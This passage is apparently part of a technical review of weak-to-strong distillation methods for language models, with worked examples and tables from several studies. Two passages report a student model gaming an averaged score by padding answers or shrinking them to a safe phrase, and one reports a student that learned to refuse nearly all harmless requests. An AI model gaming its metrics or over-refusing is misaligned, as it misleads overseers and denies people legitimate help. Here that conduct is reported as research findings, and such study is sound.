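| R1-Distill-1.5B (28.5) | JustRL-1.5B (51.3) | Same size, more trained, higher-scoring | Closed more than 80% of the gap |
| R1-Distill-1.5B (28.5) | R1-Distill-7B (56.7) | Larger, higher-scoring | No improvement |

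The second row is the cleanest test of the ceiling argument. The supervisor is an earlier version of the student, so the student can represent the supervisor's probabilities. Training removed everything that reinforcement learning had added.

The student didn't benefit from the larger supervisor's higher score. Training towards R1-Distill-7B left the 1.5-billion-parameter student at about the same low level whether it started at the level of R1-Distill-1.5B or well above it. Li and colleagues explain this by the "thinking pattern" that the two R1-Distill models share: trained on the same data, they give nearly the same probabilities on the student's text, though the larger model solves many more problems. The training losses fit this explanation, since R1-Distill-1.5B's loss was small from the start and changed little when it trained towards the 7-billion-parameter model. A 1.5-billion-parameter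 model may already be about as close to R1-Distill-7B as this training can bring it.

A supervisor's test score therefore doesn't reliably predict whether that supervisor will help a student. These experiments tested only mathematics and measured only scores, so they show that students lost ability but not whether they picked up their supervisors' particular errors.

### Scoring tokens separately or by what follows

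In the token-level method described so far, a token's score depends only on the two models' probabilities at that position. A sequence-level method minimises the reverse KL between the two models' distributions over whole texts, so the update for each token also depends on the scores of all the tokens after it.

Strauss and colleagues show that this creates a "future agreement bias". The student learns to favour tokens after which the two models agree, even if the supervisor gives those tokens a low probability. They prove that the sequence-level gradient is the same as training each token towards an altered supervisor:

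```
altered w(v|s)  ∝  w(v|s) · exp( −KL(v) )

KL(v) = reverse KL between the two models' continuations after token v
```

Suppose the two models' continuations in the three-token example differ by 0.5 after the wrong token, 2 after the right one and 0 after the third. The altered probabilities are then 72%, 8% and 20%, instead of 60%, 30% and 10%. The right token loses most of its probability because the two models would continue from it differently.

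In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter teacher refused 17.5% of a set of harmless requests. The 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on it with the sequence-level method refused nearly all of them, while token-level training didn't cause this problem. A likely reason is that refusals are short and formulaic, so the two models predict similar endings once one has begun.

With a weak supervisor, this bias could be worse. The two models' predictions probably differ most after a step that only the stronger model can build on, so sequence-level training would steer the student away from such steps. This is a prediction, since the teacher in the refusal experiment was larger than the student. The bias disappears once the two models agree everywhere, so both methods have the same ceiling. If training stops before then, the bias affects what the student has learned.

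### Stopping before the student becomes a copy

Stopping early is the simplest way to avoid the ceiling. In the three-token example, suppose the student subtracts the whole reverse-KL gradient from its logits at each update:

| Updates | Wrong | Right | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| 1 | 31% | 57% | 12% |
| 2 | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| 3 | 49% | 39% | 12% |

The right token remains the student's most likely choice until the third update, one update longer than with forward KL. But every update makes this token less likely, so for this token alone it would be best not to train at all. Early stopping helps only if the student gains something useful elsewhere, such as a better way of setting out solutions, before it loses too much on tokens like this one.

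Wang and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that the useful part of training can come early. Their student improved fastest at first with the two lowest-scoring of the four teachers, but it soon stopped improving, especially on harder problems. But all four teachers scored higher than the student before training, so the experiment doesn't show whether a student that starts with a higher score than its teacher gains anything before it declines. Choosing when to stop training also requires problems with known answers, which may not exist if the goal is to supervise work that nobody can check.

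### Checking whether the scores favour right answers

Wang and colleagues propose a test of whether a supervisor's scores point in a useful direction. They call it informativeness:

```
informativeness = average score per token in the student's right answers
                  − average score per token in its wrong answers
```

If right answers average −0.05 per token and wrong ones −0.12, informativeness is +0.07, so training favours right answers. A negative value means training favours wrong answers. If the weak model makes the same mistakes as the student, the value could be close to zero.

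They measured informativeness while training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with four teachers that all scored higher than it did. With the two lowest-scoring teachers, informativeness stayed near zero, and the student improved quickly and then levelled off. With a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher trained with reinforcement learning, informativeness started negative and later became positive, and this student ended up best. With the highest-scoring teacher, a 4-billion-parameter model also trained with reinforcement learning, informativeness stayed negative, and the student stayed near 2% on the 2025 AIME.

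The 2% in that last result is hard to reconcile with the paper's table of final scores, unless the runs differed in length or settings. For the same test, pair of models and kind of training, the table lists 13.5%, and it lists 13.7% with the supposedly much better teacher.

Scores that favour right answers also don't guarantee that training works. Li and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher average score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% would be chance. The figure was 73% for JustRL-1.5B, which improved its student, and 75% for R1-Distill-7B, which didn't. They suggest that R1-Distill-7B's scores push in different directions at different positions and partly cancel out, but they haven't tested this. A measure like informativeness may therefore be better at ruling out bad supervisors than at picking good ones, and it also requires knowing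 the right answers.

Averaging the scores over a whole answer can itself let the student raise its score without improving the answer. Suppose a wrong answer has 500 tokens and a total score of −50, or −0.1 per token. If the student adds 1,500 filler tokens that each score zero, the average rises to −0.025, though the answer is still wrong. Wang and colleagues saw students' answers grow to the length limit and, in another run, shrink to a safe opening phrase. In both cases, the average score rose while accuracy fell.

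Limiting extreme scores helped. With the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, the student's average over seven tests was 28.1% with unmodified scores, 28.6% with extreme scores cut off, and 30.4% with large scores compressed logarithmically. Both changes keep the sign of every score, so neither can correct a misleading preference.

### Following the supervisor only where it helps

The most direct solution is to check whether a token the supervisor prefers would help the student. *When to Follow the Teacher* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) does this with the advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning. A token's advantage is the student's chance of success if it writes that token and finishes the answer itself, minus its average chance of success from the same prefix. The method multiplies the supervisor's probability for each token by the token's advantage and trains the student on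 the result.

In the three-token example, suppose the student reaches a correct answer 90% of the time after the right token and 20% of the time after either of the others. Its average chance is 69%:

| Token | Supervisor's probability | Advantage | Training weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 60% | −0.49 | −0.29 |
| Right | 30% | +0.21 | +0.06 |
| Third | 10% | −0.49 | −0.05 |

The token to which the supervisor gives the highest probability now gets the largest negative weight, so training makes it less likely and the correct token more likely, whereas plain distillation would do the opposite.

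Calculating every advantage directly would require the student to finish the answer many times from every possible token, so Sabbaghi and colleagues estimate the whole objective from the student's ordinary answers and whether each was correct. After a correct answer, training reinforces the tokens the student wrote, especially those the supervisor also favours, and discourages the supervisor's alternatives. After a wrong answer, it does the reverse.

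They prove that a small enough update of this kind can't lower the student's expected success, even if the supervisor is no better than the student. Plain forward-KL distillation has no such guarantee. Its effect depends on the average advantage of the tokens the supervisor prefers, which can be negative even if the supervisor scores higher overall, and is −0.28 in the example. The proof assumes exact updates, which real training only approximates.

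Sabbaghi and colleagues took 512 answers from a 1.7-billion-parameter student and found the position in each answer where the student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher disagreed most. They replaced the student's token there with the one the teacher rated most likely, then had the student finish the answer. This corrected a wrong answer in 9.6% of cases and made a right answer wrong in 9.8%. The teacher was larger than the student and scored higher, so suggestions from a model weaker than the student might well do more harm than good.

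With that teacher, the student's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 14.7% to 32.1% with forward-KL distillation, 32.6% with reverse KL and 35.0% with advantage weighting. Reinforcement learning without a teacher reached 22.3%. No experiment used a teacher weaker than its student. With a weaker teacher, the answer key would determine which tokens to encourage, and the teacher's probabilities would only determine how much weight each token gets. The method can therefore protect a student from a weak model's errors only where someone can check the final answers without relying on the weak model.

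## Which format gives the better student in direct comparisons?

Neither format is clearly better. Two studies trained the same student from the same smaller teacher in both formats. In one, the students' average scores differed by at most one point. In the other, the student trained on text scored three points higher on average, but an automatic check had removed the teacher's wrong solutions from that text. The student trained on token probabilities, through on-policy distillation, had no such check applied to its training.

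Both studies changed several things besides the format, so their scores compare whole training recipes. A third study, which varied some of these factors separately, found that the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate usually mattered more than which model wrote the training text, though its teachers were stronger than its students.

### Two comparisons with a smaller teacher

Yu and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student and two 4-billion-parameter teachers, one trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics and the other on code. They fine-tuned one copy of the student on text. They trained another by on-policy distillation, using reverse KL over the teacher's 32 likeliest tokens at each position. In a second version, a single student learned both subjects, and each problem went to the teacher for that subject. The scores are averages over four mathematics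 competitions and three sets of programming problems:

| Model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher for the subject | 48.8 | 61.5 |
| Student before training | 17.0 | 57.6 |
| Text, one teacher | 45.7 | 59.7 |
| On-policy distillation, one teacher | 46.5 | 58.7 |
| Text, two teachers | 46.8 | 60.4 |
| On-policy distillation, two teachers | 46.5 | 59.5 |

Both formats raised the student's mathematics score by almost 30 points, and the resulting scores differed by less than one point. On-policy distillation gave the higher mathematics score with one teacher, and text gave the higher score in the other three comparisons.

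Differences this small could easily be chance. Park and colleagues estimated that, with 16 answers per problem, their teacher's score on the 2024 AIME had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points when it answered the same questions again. Yu and colleagues collected 32 answers per problem and averaged four competitions, which should reduce the standard deviation to about 0.5 points for one student and 0.7 for the difference between two. The difference of 0.8 on mathematics is about one such standard deviation, and this estimate doesn't include variation between training runs.

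Text's advantage on code also came from different tests in the two versions. With one teacher, it came entirely from LiveCodeBench, where text scored 24.8 and on-policy distillation scored 22.0. With two teachers, the LiveCodeBench scores were almost equal (25.7 and 25.6), and most of the advantage came from MBPP+ (71.4 and 69.5). A real advantage would probably have shown up on the same tests both times.

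In the paper's appendix, Yu and colleagues give the settings for on-policy distillation but don't explain how they generated the fine-tuning text or whether they removed wrong solutions. We therefore can't tell from the results how well a student does when trained on a weak model's unchecked text.

Park and colleagues describe their text in more detail. They compared the two formats on the 2024 AIME and two kinds of puzzle, again with 4-billion-parameter teachers and 8-billion-parameter students from the Qwen3 family. In Knights & Knaves, the model must work out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth. In String Manipulation, it must rewrite a string of letters according to set rules.

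| Model | AIME 2024 | Knights & Knaves | String Manipulation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 42.50 | 57.50 | 32.00 | 44.00 |
| Student before training | 25.63 | 11.00 | 3.00 | 13.21 |
| Student, checked text | 45.42 | 62.50 | 38.00 | 48.64 |
| Student, on-policy distillation | 46.92 | 55.00 | 35.10 | 45.67 |

The training text came from the correct-only method of Yuan and colleagues. The teacher wrote eight solutions to each of 9,600 prompts, and an automatic checker selected one correct and complete solution per prompt. Prompts were dropped if all eight solutions failed. The student then trained on the selected solutions three times. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote eight answers to each prompt, and these were not checked.

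The on-policy scores are averages over five checkpoints (copies of the student saved after 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 updates), so they reflect how fast the student learned as well as how good it became. The text scores are probably final scores, although according to the table's caption they are averages too. Park and colleagues plot the text-trained student's final performance as a single line. Each text score also equals a whole number of correct answers in a single evaluation, with 218 of 480 on AIME, 125 of 200 on Knights & Knaves and 76 of 200 on String Manipulation. If the scores were averages of five evaluations, the chance of all three being whole numbers of correct answers would be about 1 in 125.

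Averaging may therefore put on-policy distillation at a disadvantage on the puzzles, because the average includes scores from before the student levelled off. On AIME, averaging could favour on-policy distillation, because the student briefly scored above its teacher after 30 updates and then fell back towards the teacher's level. Park and colleagues suspect that longer answers had temporarily reactivated a reasoning mode that the team had switched off.

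If the text-trained students' scores vary as much as their teachers' do, the difference on AIME is within one standard deviation and the differences on the puzzles are slightly more than two standard deviations. Text probably produced the better student on the puzzles, at least with this recipe.

### What differed besides the format

Park and colleagues' two recipes differ in at least six ways:

| | Text | On-policy distillation |
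|---|---|---|
| Which model writes the text | Teacher | Student |
| Signal at each position | The next token in the text | A score for the token the student drew |
| Direction of the KL | Forward | Reverse |
| Check for correct answers | Yes | No |
| Amount of text | Up to 9,600 solutions, used three times | 76,800 answers, used once |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.000001 |

The check for correct answers adds information that the teacher doesn't have. If the teacher solves a problem 30% of the time, eight attempts have a 94% chance of producing at least one solution that passes, and the student then trains only on correct solutions. On-policy distillation trains the student towards the teacher, which gets this problem wrong 70% of the time.

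Keeping only the correct solutions could account for the whole three-point advantage of text. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, training on only the correct solutions gave average scores 1.1 to 5.2 points higher than training on all of them.

The on-policy recipe also scored only the tokens the student sampled, so the result doesn't show how well a student would do if trained on the teacher's full distribution. Yu and colleagues came closer to that by using the teacher's top 32 tokens.

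In both studies, the teachers were smaller than their students but outscored them before training, by about 30 points on Yu and colleagues' mathematics tests and across Park and colleagues' three tasks. Park and colleagues chose teacher checkpoints that scored between the untrained student and the same student after reinforcement learning.

These experiments therefore can't show which format is safer when the supervisor is less accurate than the student. Each format has made a stronger student worse in other experiments, but the models and tasks differed too much to compare the damage.

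### Separating the author, the KL direction and the learning rate

Piskorz and colleagues varied three of these factors independently: whether the teacher or the student wrote the text, whether training used forward or reverse KL, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Their main students had 1 billion parameters and their teachers had 8 billion. They first trained a separate teacher on each of three tasks (medical questions, science questions and arithmetic puzzles), so the teachers were better at the task than their students as well as larger. This is ordinary distillation from a strong model to a weak one, and it resembles the two earlier comparisons only in that the student starts out worse at the task than its teacher.

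In the main experiments, the students trained on full distributions for 150 updates, with three runs for each combination. On the medical questions, the average accuracies were:

| Text written by | KL | Lower learning rate | Higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Forward | 68.2% | 62.8% |
| Student | Forward | 67.0% | 55.7% |
| Teacher | Reverse | 5.7% | 46.0% |
| Student | Reverse | 69.3% | 59.3% |

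The usual comparison between text and on-policy distillation corresponds to the first and last rows, because fine-tuning on sampled text follows the forward-KL gradient on average. At the lower learning rate, the on-policy student is 1.1 points ahead. At the higher one, which is five times as large, it is 3.5 points behind. Park and colleagues' learning rates differed by a factor of 20, so the learning rate may have affected their result too. (A different learning rate for each method isn't necessarily unfair, since each may have its own best setting.)

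Comparing only those two rows would also hide the effect of the KL direction. At the lower learning rate, forward KL worked about equally well with either model's text, but reverse KL worked well only with the student's. The 5.7% result varied widely between runs and also depended on the teacher's sampling temperature. It rose to 27.0% when Piskorz and colleagues raised that temperature from 0.5 to 1 without changing how they calculated the training targets.

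Forward KL averaged 71% to 73% across the three tasks with either model's text and either learning rate. Reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. The best average was 73% with the teacher's text and 72% with the student's.

Piskorz and colleagues explain this difference through the gradients. The forward-KL gradient for a token's logit is a difference between two probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1 in size. The reverse-KL gradient depends on the logarithm of their ratio, which has no such limit. Suppose the student divides its probability evenly between two tokens, while the teacher gives the first a probability of one in 100,000 and the second the rest. The gradient for the first token is 0.5 under forward KL and 2.9 under reverse KL. If the teacher instead gives the first token a probability of one in ten billion, the forward-KL gradient stays at 0.5 but the reverse-KL gradient doubles to 5.8.

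Under reverse KL, a few such positions can therefore dominate an update, and the model that writes the text determines how often they occur. This fits another of their tests, in which reverse KL became much less accurate when they stopped clipping large gradients, while forward KL still worked well even at larger learning rates.

The text also came from blends of the two models, which ranged from one that exaggerated the teacher's preferences to one that exaggerated the student's. On arithmetic puzzles with three numbers, students trained with forward KL scored above 80% with every blend. At the lower learning rate, students trained with reverse KL did much better when the text favoured the student's preferences than when it favoured the teacher's.

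### Where the student's own text had an advantage

The student's own text helped most when the test was harder than the training problems. Piskorz and colleagues took the students trained on puzzles with three numbers and tested them on puzzles with four. At the lower learning rate, students trained on more of their own text scored 10% to 15% higher under both forward and reverse KL.

This might help explain Park and colleagues' mixed results. Their puzzle tests used the same kinds of puzzle as the training data, and the text-trained students did better on them. AIME differed more from the training problems, and the text-trained students did no better there. This explanation is speculative, because there were only three tasks and only one of the two recipes included answer checking.

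The advantage on harder puzzles didn't reliably last after reinforcement learning on four-number puzzles. Some students trained on the teacher's text began this stage with almost no correct answers and ended it with the highest scores, while some trained with reverse KL improved quickly and then collapsed. So the format that gives the better student at the end of distillation may not be the better preparation for further training.

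On-policy distillation also did well in a test with longer solutions. The student and teacher both had 1.5 billion parameters, but the teacher specialised in mathematics. The student started at 53.1% on a set of MATH problems, and the eight combinations of settings reached peaks between 53.3% and 59.0%. Training on the student's own text with reverse KL gave the highest peak. This evidence is only suggestive, because each combination had a single run and the researchers used the same test to pick each run's best checkpoint and to report its score.

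Piskorz and colleagues found that the learning rate affected the student's other abilities much more than the source of the training text did, although some researchers have argued that training on the student's own text also protects those abilities. At the lower rate, average scores on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. At the higher rate, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whichever model had written the text.

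Yu and colleagues ran a smaller test of this kind. After on-policy distillation on mathematics alone, their student's score on graduate-level science questions rose from 38.9 to 54.4, and its instruction-following score fell from 26.3 to 25.9. They didn't report these scores for the text-trained student, so the test can't show which format better preserves other abilities.

### One token or a full distribution

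The narrow question of format is whether a student learns more from a full distribution than from a single token when everything else is the same. Piskorz and colleagues came closest to answering it when they replaced the full distribution at each position with one randomly sampled token. Their main conclusions did not change.

This suggests that the differences in Yu and colleagues' and Park and colleagues' results come more from answer checking, who wrote the text or the training settings than from how many token probabilities the student received. But that test used a stronger teacher. None of these comparisons tested full distributions against single tokens on the same text with a smaller teacher, let alone one less accurate than its student.

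The scores are so close that compute may be a better reason to choose one format. Yu and colleagues' on-policy training took 868 seconds per update, or about 24 hours for 100 updates on two GPUs, and the student spent most of that time writing answers. With text supervision, the smaller model writes the answers, and only once. Piskorz and colleagues recommend that future studies of on-policy distillation always include a comparison with training on the teacher's text, partly because training on text takes less compute.

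## Can the gains from a weak model's training be passed on without its limits?

The gains can largely be passed on without the weak model's limits, at least on problems whose answers a program can check. Several strong models, including some that already outscored the weak model, have improved by learning how training changed the weak model's probabilities instead of learning the probabilities themselves. But the change includes side effects of the training and still depends partly on what the weak model can do. In one set of tests, a simple version of the method did worse than plain on-policy distillation.

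Researchers call the change a policy shift, because "policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for a model's probabilities over its next action. Write *w*₀ for the weak model's probabilities before a stage of training and *w*₁ for its probabilities afterwards:

```
shift(v|s) = log w₁(v|s) − log w₀(v|s)
```

If training left a token's probability alone, its shift is zero, however likely the token was to begin with.

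### Subtracting what the weak model already preferred

Suppose a weak model's logits for three tokens are (2, 0, 0) before training and (2, 1, 0) afterwards, while the strong model's are (0, 1, 2). Training raised the second logit by 1 and did nothing else. The strong model can either match the trained weak model or add the shift to its own logits, which gives (0, 2, 2):

| Model | First token | Second token | Third token |
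|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model before training | 79% | 11% | 11% |
| Weak model after training | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Strong model | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| Strong model after matching the trained weak model | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Strong model after adding the shift | 6% | 47% | 47% |

Matching raises the first token from 9% to 67%, although the weak model's training had nothing to do with that preference. It also leaves the second token, the only one whose logit the training raised, at 24%. Adding the shift nearly doubles the second token's probability and leaves the first one unlikely. (Subtracting log-probabilities instead of logits gives a shift of −0.17, 0.83 and −0.17. Softmax ignores a constant added to every logit, so the result is the same.)

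The shift contains no information about which token is right. If the third token is right, adding the shift lowers its probability from 67% to 47%, while matching lowers it to 9%. The subtraction removes the weak model's earlier preferences but not any mistakes that the training introduced.

### Why the shift resembles a reward

The shift has a second interpretation, as an estimate of the reward used to train the weak model. This interpretation comes from KL-regularised reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and penalises it for moving away from its starting point. If *r* is the reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, and β sets the size of the penalty, training looks for the probabilities *w* that maximise:

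```
average of r(x,y) under w  −  β · KL(w ‖ w₀)
```

The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by an exponential of its reward, then divides by a number *Z* so that the probabilities sum to 1:

```
w*(y|x) = w₀(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)
```

To see why, solve this equation for *r* and substitute it into the objective, which becomes β log *Z*(*x*) − β KL(*w* ‖ *w*\*). The first term doesn't depend on *w*, and the second is never positive, so the maximum comes when *w* equals *w*\*. Taking logarithms of the solution gives:

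```
log w*(y|x) − log w₀(y|x) = r(x,y)/β − log Z(x)
```

The left-hand side is the shift for the whole answer. *Z* is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so the shift ranks those answers exactly as the reward does. It doesn't give the size of the reward, because the two sets of probabilities don't determine β. If the three tokens were complete answers, the second one's reward would be higher than the others' by 1 with β = 1, and by 0.1 with β = 0.1.

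The derivation assumes that training included the KL penalty and reached the best solution. Feng and colleagues and Park and colleagues trained their own weak models without the penalty, as did the team that supplied Yu and colleagues' weak models. Removing the penalty sets β to zero, and the formula no longer holds. For these models, the shift shows what training changed, but it probably tracks the reward only roughly.

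Even where the formula holds exactly, the weak model's limits affect the shift for individual tokens. Summing *w*\* over all the answers that continue from a token shows that the token's shift depends on how well the untrained weak model would do from there. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and β is 1. If the untrained weak model would succeed 10% of the time after a direct step and 60% of the time after a detour, the detour's shift is higher by 0.55. The shift would still favour the detour even if a stronger model would succeed 95% of the time after either step.

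### Direct-OPD: the shift as a score

Feng and colleagues use the shift to score the student's own text. Their method, Direct On-Policy Distillation (Direct-OPD), has three steps:

1. The student writes four answers to each prompt, with at most 2,048 tokens per answer.
2. Both versions of the weak model, from before and after reinforcement learning, process the answers. At each position, their probabilities give a shift for each of the student's 16 likeliest tokens.
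3. Training makes tokens with a positive shift more likely and those with a negative shift less likely. A KL penalty discourages the student from moving far from its own starting point.

In plain on-policy distillation, the score compares the weak model with the student. In Direct-OPD, it compares the weak model with its earlier self. If *p*₀ stands for the student's starting probabilities, the ideal end point at each prefix is:

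```
target(v|s) ∝ p₀(v|s) · exp( k · shift(v|s) ),   where k = 1 / weight of the KL penalty
```

With a penalty weight of 1, the target in the example is the last row of the table, with 6%, 47% and 47%.

The main test used the shift between R1-Distill-1.5B and JustRL-1.5B, the version of that model after reinforcement learning. A second test used another 1.5-billion-parameter pair, which ends in a model called QuestA. The table gives the students' scores before and after 300 steps of training:

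| Student | Weak model after its training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | JustRL (51.3 and 37.5) | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | JustRL | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | JustRL | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | QuestA (72.5 and 62.3) | 48.3 → 59.0 | 36.8 → 43.1 |
| R1-Distill-7B | QuestA | 56.3 → 61.2 | 39.5 → 44.0 |

R1-Distill-7B and Qwen3-4B outscored JustRL before training and still improved. The comparison is clearest for R1-Distill-7B, because plain distillation towards JustRL lowered its score on the 2024 test to roughly 50. The gains are also larger than the noise visible in the table, where two measurements of R1-Distill-7B's starting scores differ by 0.4 and 1.0 points.

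QuestA scores more than 20 points higher than JustRL on both tests, but its shift didn't help the students more than JustRL's did. Reinforcement learning had raised QuestA's score on the 2024 test by 10.7 points and JustRL's by 22.8. A high-scoring weak model isn't necessarily a good source, since the shift reflects only what its training added.

The students did more than imitate the weak model. Feng and colleagues measured how many of the student's most likely tokens were also among the weak model's most likely tokens. This overlap rose for R1-Distill-7B, which reasoned in a similar way to the weak model before training. It stayed lower in pairings of less similar models, but scores still improved.

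The transfer to Qwen3-1.7B took about four hours on eight A100 processors, not counting the weak model's reinforcement learning. On 32 processors, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 160 hours for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 320 hours for a 7-billion-parameter one. Including the small model's training, transferring its shift therefore takes about half the processor time of training the large model directly. Shifts taken after 600 or more steps gave the larger model higher AIME 2025 scores than direct reinforcement learning reached in a similar time. The shift after 300 steps was less useful.

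### W2S-OPD: the shift added to the student's own logits

Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation (W2S-OPD), by Yu and colleagues, turns the shift into a teacher. It starts from a frozen copy of the untrained student and adds the difference between two weak models' logits:

```
proxy teacher = softmax( student's original logits + k · (better weak model − worse weak model) )
```

The student then writes answers and learns to match this proxy teacher by ordinary on-policy distillation with reverse KL. If the better weak model was made by training the worse one with reinforcement learning, and *k* is 1, the proxy teacher's probabilities in the three-token example are again 6%, 47% and 47%. For the same *k*, W2S-OPD and Direct-OPD therefore have the same ideal target at each prefix, although they approach it differently.

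Yu and colleagues tested it on the 8-billion-parameter student from their comparison of text with plain on-policy distillation, using the shift in the same 4-billion-parameter weak models. The average scores on the same mathematics and programming problems were:

| Model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model before its training | 14.9 | 54.8 |
| Weak model after its training | 48.8 | 61.5 |
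| Student before training | 17.0 | 57.6 |
| Student, plain on-policy distillation | 46.5 | 58.7 |
| Student, W2S-OPD | 51.8 | 60.9 |
| Student, W2S-OPD with both subjects at once | 52.1 | 61.1 |

On mathematics, the student outscored its weak supervisor by three points and plain distillation by five, far more than the sampling noise of such averages. On code, it scored slightly below the weak model and only about a point above another student trained on the weak model's text, which scored 59.7. After training on mathematics alone, the first student's score for following instructions rose from 26.3 to 27.0, whereas plain distillation lowered it slightly.

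The two weak models don't have to be versions of the same model. In a stricter test, Yu and colleagues used the difference between a 4-billion-parameter model and a 0.6-billion-parameter one, neither of which had any extra training. Both were smaller than the student and scored lower on mathematics, averaging 14.9 and 1.7 against its 17.0. The student still improved to 23.0 on mathematics and from 57.6 to 58.8 on code. Almost half of the mathematics gain came from a single competition, where the score rose from 9.0 to 20.1.

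The reward interpretation doesn't cover this case, because neither weak model was trained from the other. The method assumes that whatever distinguishes a 4-billion-parameter model from a much smaller 0.6-billion-parameter one would also improve an 8-billion-parameter model. A larger difference in size between the weak models seems to help, since replacing the 0.6-billion-parameter model with a 1.7-billion-parameter one reduced the student's score from 23.0 to 21.7.

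They also obtained a difference from a single 4-billion-parameter model by giving it a correct hint in one copy of the prompt and a wrong hint in the other. This raised the student's score from 17.0 to 18.4 on mathematics and from 57.6 to 58.7 on code. The method needs a reference solution for each training problem, so it doesn't suit problems that nobody can solve.

An automatic classifier labelled the 1% of tokens with the largest shifts from reinforcement learning in 200 of the student's solutions. Planning accounted for 15.7% of these tokens, compared with 8.6% of all tokens, while carrying out the steps accounted for 24.0%, compared with 40.7%. This fits the earlier evidence from written solutions, where students seemed to learn mainly how to organise their work.

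### OPRD: an answer check decides the direction

Direct-OPD and W2S-OPD both train the student towards a target that depends on the shift, so a misleading shift gives a misleading target. On-Policy Reverse Distillation (OPRD), by Park and colleagues, avoids this by combining the shift with reinforcement learning:

1. The student writes eight answers to each prompt, and a program checks them. Answers that score above the prompt's average get a positive weight, and those below it get a negative one.
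2. As in ordinary reinforcement learning, these weights determine how much to raise or lower the logit of each token.
3. The two versions of the weak model supply the shift at the same prefix. The method keeps its direction but discards its size.
4. The update has one part along the direction of the shift and another at right angles to it. The method multiplies the first part by up to 1.5 and leaves the second alone.

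In the three-token example, the shift favours the second token. Suppose the student's answer turns out to be right and has a weight of 1. The table shows the change to the three logits, where a positive number makes a token more likely:

| Token the student wrote | Ordinary reinforcement learning | OPRD at full strength |
|---|---|---|
| Second | (−0.09, 0.76, −0.67) | (−0.28, 1.13, −0.85) |
| Third | (−0.09, −0.24, 0.33) | (−0.03, −0.37, 0.40) |

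If the student succeeded with the second token, OPRD reinforces that token more strongly. If the student succeeded with the third, OPRD reinforces the third more strongly and pushes the second down further, even though the weak model's training had favoured the second. OPRD takes the direction of the update from the answer check and uses the shift to determine which part of it to enlarge.

Park and colleagues describe a case from a 2025 AIME problem in which the student was adding numbers that total 2016. The student's most likely next token led straight to the total. The token the shift favoured most, a 5, led it through an intermediate sum: 252 + 504 = 756, then 756 + 1260 = 2016. Both routes are correct, and the longer one might help a model that can't do the whole sum at once. Direct-OPD or W2S-OPD would push the student towards the 5. OPRD raises the probability of the direct token and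 lowers that of the 5 when an answer that takes the direct route is correct.

OPRD only enlarges part of an existing update, so the rescaled update is zero exactly when the original is. The method therefore doesn't create a new point near the weak model where training could stop. Park and colleagues prove this for the logits of a fixed answer and note that it may not hold for the parameters of a whole network.

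They tested it in four areas, with students about twice as large as their weak models. The students' scores after training are averages over five checkpoints:

| Model | Mathematics | Puzzles | Code | Visual tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model after its training | 38.7 | 44.7 | 38.2 | 67.7 |
| Student before training | 26.0 | 5.0 | 27.7 | 54.8 |
| Student, reinforcement learning alone | 39.4 | 41.8 | 35.8 | 64.4 |
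| Student, plain on-policy distillation | 39.4 | 42.8 | 38.5 | 65.6 |
| Student, OPRD | 51.9 | 55.2 | 40.1 | 67.5 |

The gains over the other methods are large on mathematics and puzzles and small elsewhere. Some of the gain on mathematics may come from longer answers that reactivated a reasoning mode the team had switched off. This is less of a concern for the puzzle and code experiments, which used base models.

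A weak model could help even when it performed poorly itself. One scored only 29% on Knights & Knaves, a puzzle about liars and truth-tellers, but a student trained with its shift reached about 88%. The weak model's influence faded during training because a shrinking share of the student's update was in the direction of the shift.

OPRD has no effect when all eight answers to a prompt get the same score, because the update it would enlarge is zero. In an experiment with a small student whose puzzle answers were mostly invalid, OPRD stayed below 20%, while plain distillation from a larger model reached 40.5%. Like reinforcement learning, OPRD needs an answer key or a checking program, so it can't show whether weak models could supervise work that nobody can check.

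### Conflicting results for Direct-OPD

Park and colleagues also included Direct-OPD and W2S-OPD in their comparison of checked text with plain on-policy distillation, with the same three tasks and pairs of models. Direct-OPD did worse than plain on-policy distillation on all three:

| Model | AIME 2024 | Knights & Knaves | String Manipulation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 25.6 | 11.0 | 3.0 | 13.2 |
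| Direct-OPD | 35.0 | 49.2 | 29.2 | 37.8 |
| Plain on-policy distillation | 46.9 | 55.0 | 35.1 | 45.7 |
| W2S-OPD | 53.0 | 59.5 | 35.2 | 49.2 |
| OPRD | 66.9 | 73.3 | 42.2 | 60.8 |

Direct-OPD improved the students, which is consistent with the claim that a shift is useful. But the results conflict with the idea that passing on the shift is generally better than imitating the trained weak model.

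The students' starting scores may be part of the explanation. Here they started far below the trained weak models, so imitation could help them a lot before the weak model's limits mattered. R1-Distill-7B, which plain distillation damaged, started above its weak model. But starting scores can't be the whole explanation, because in both papers W2S-OPD beat plain distillation with students that started far below their weak models.

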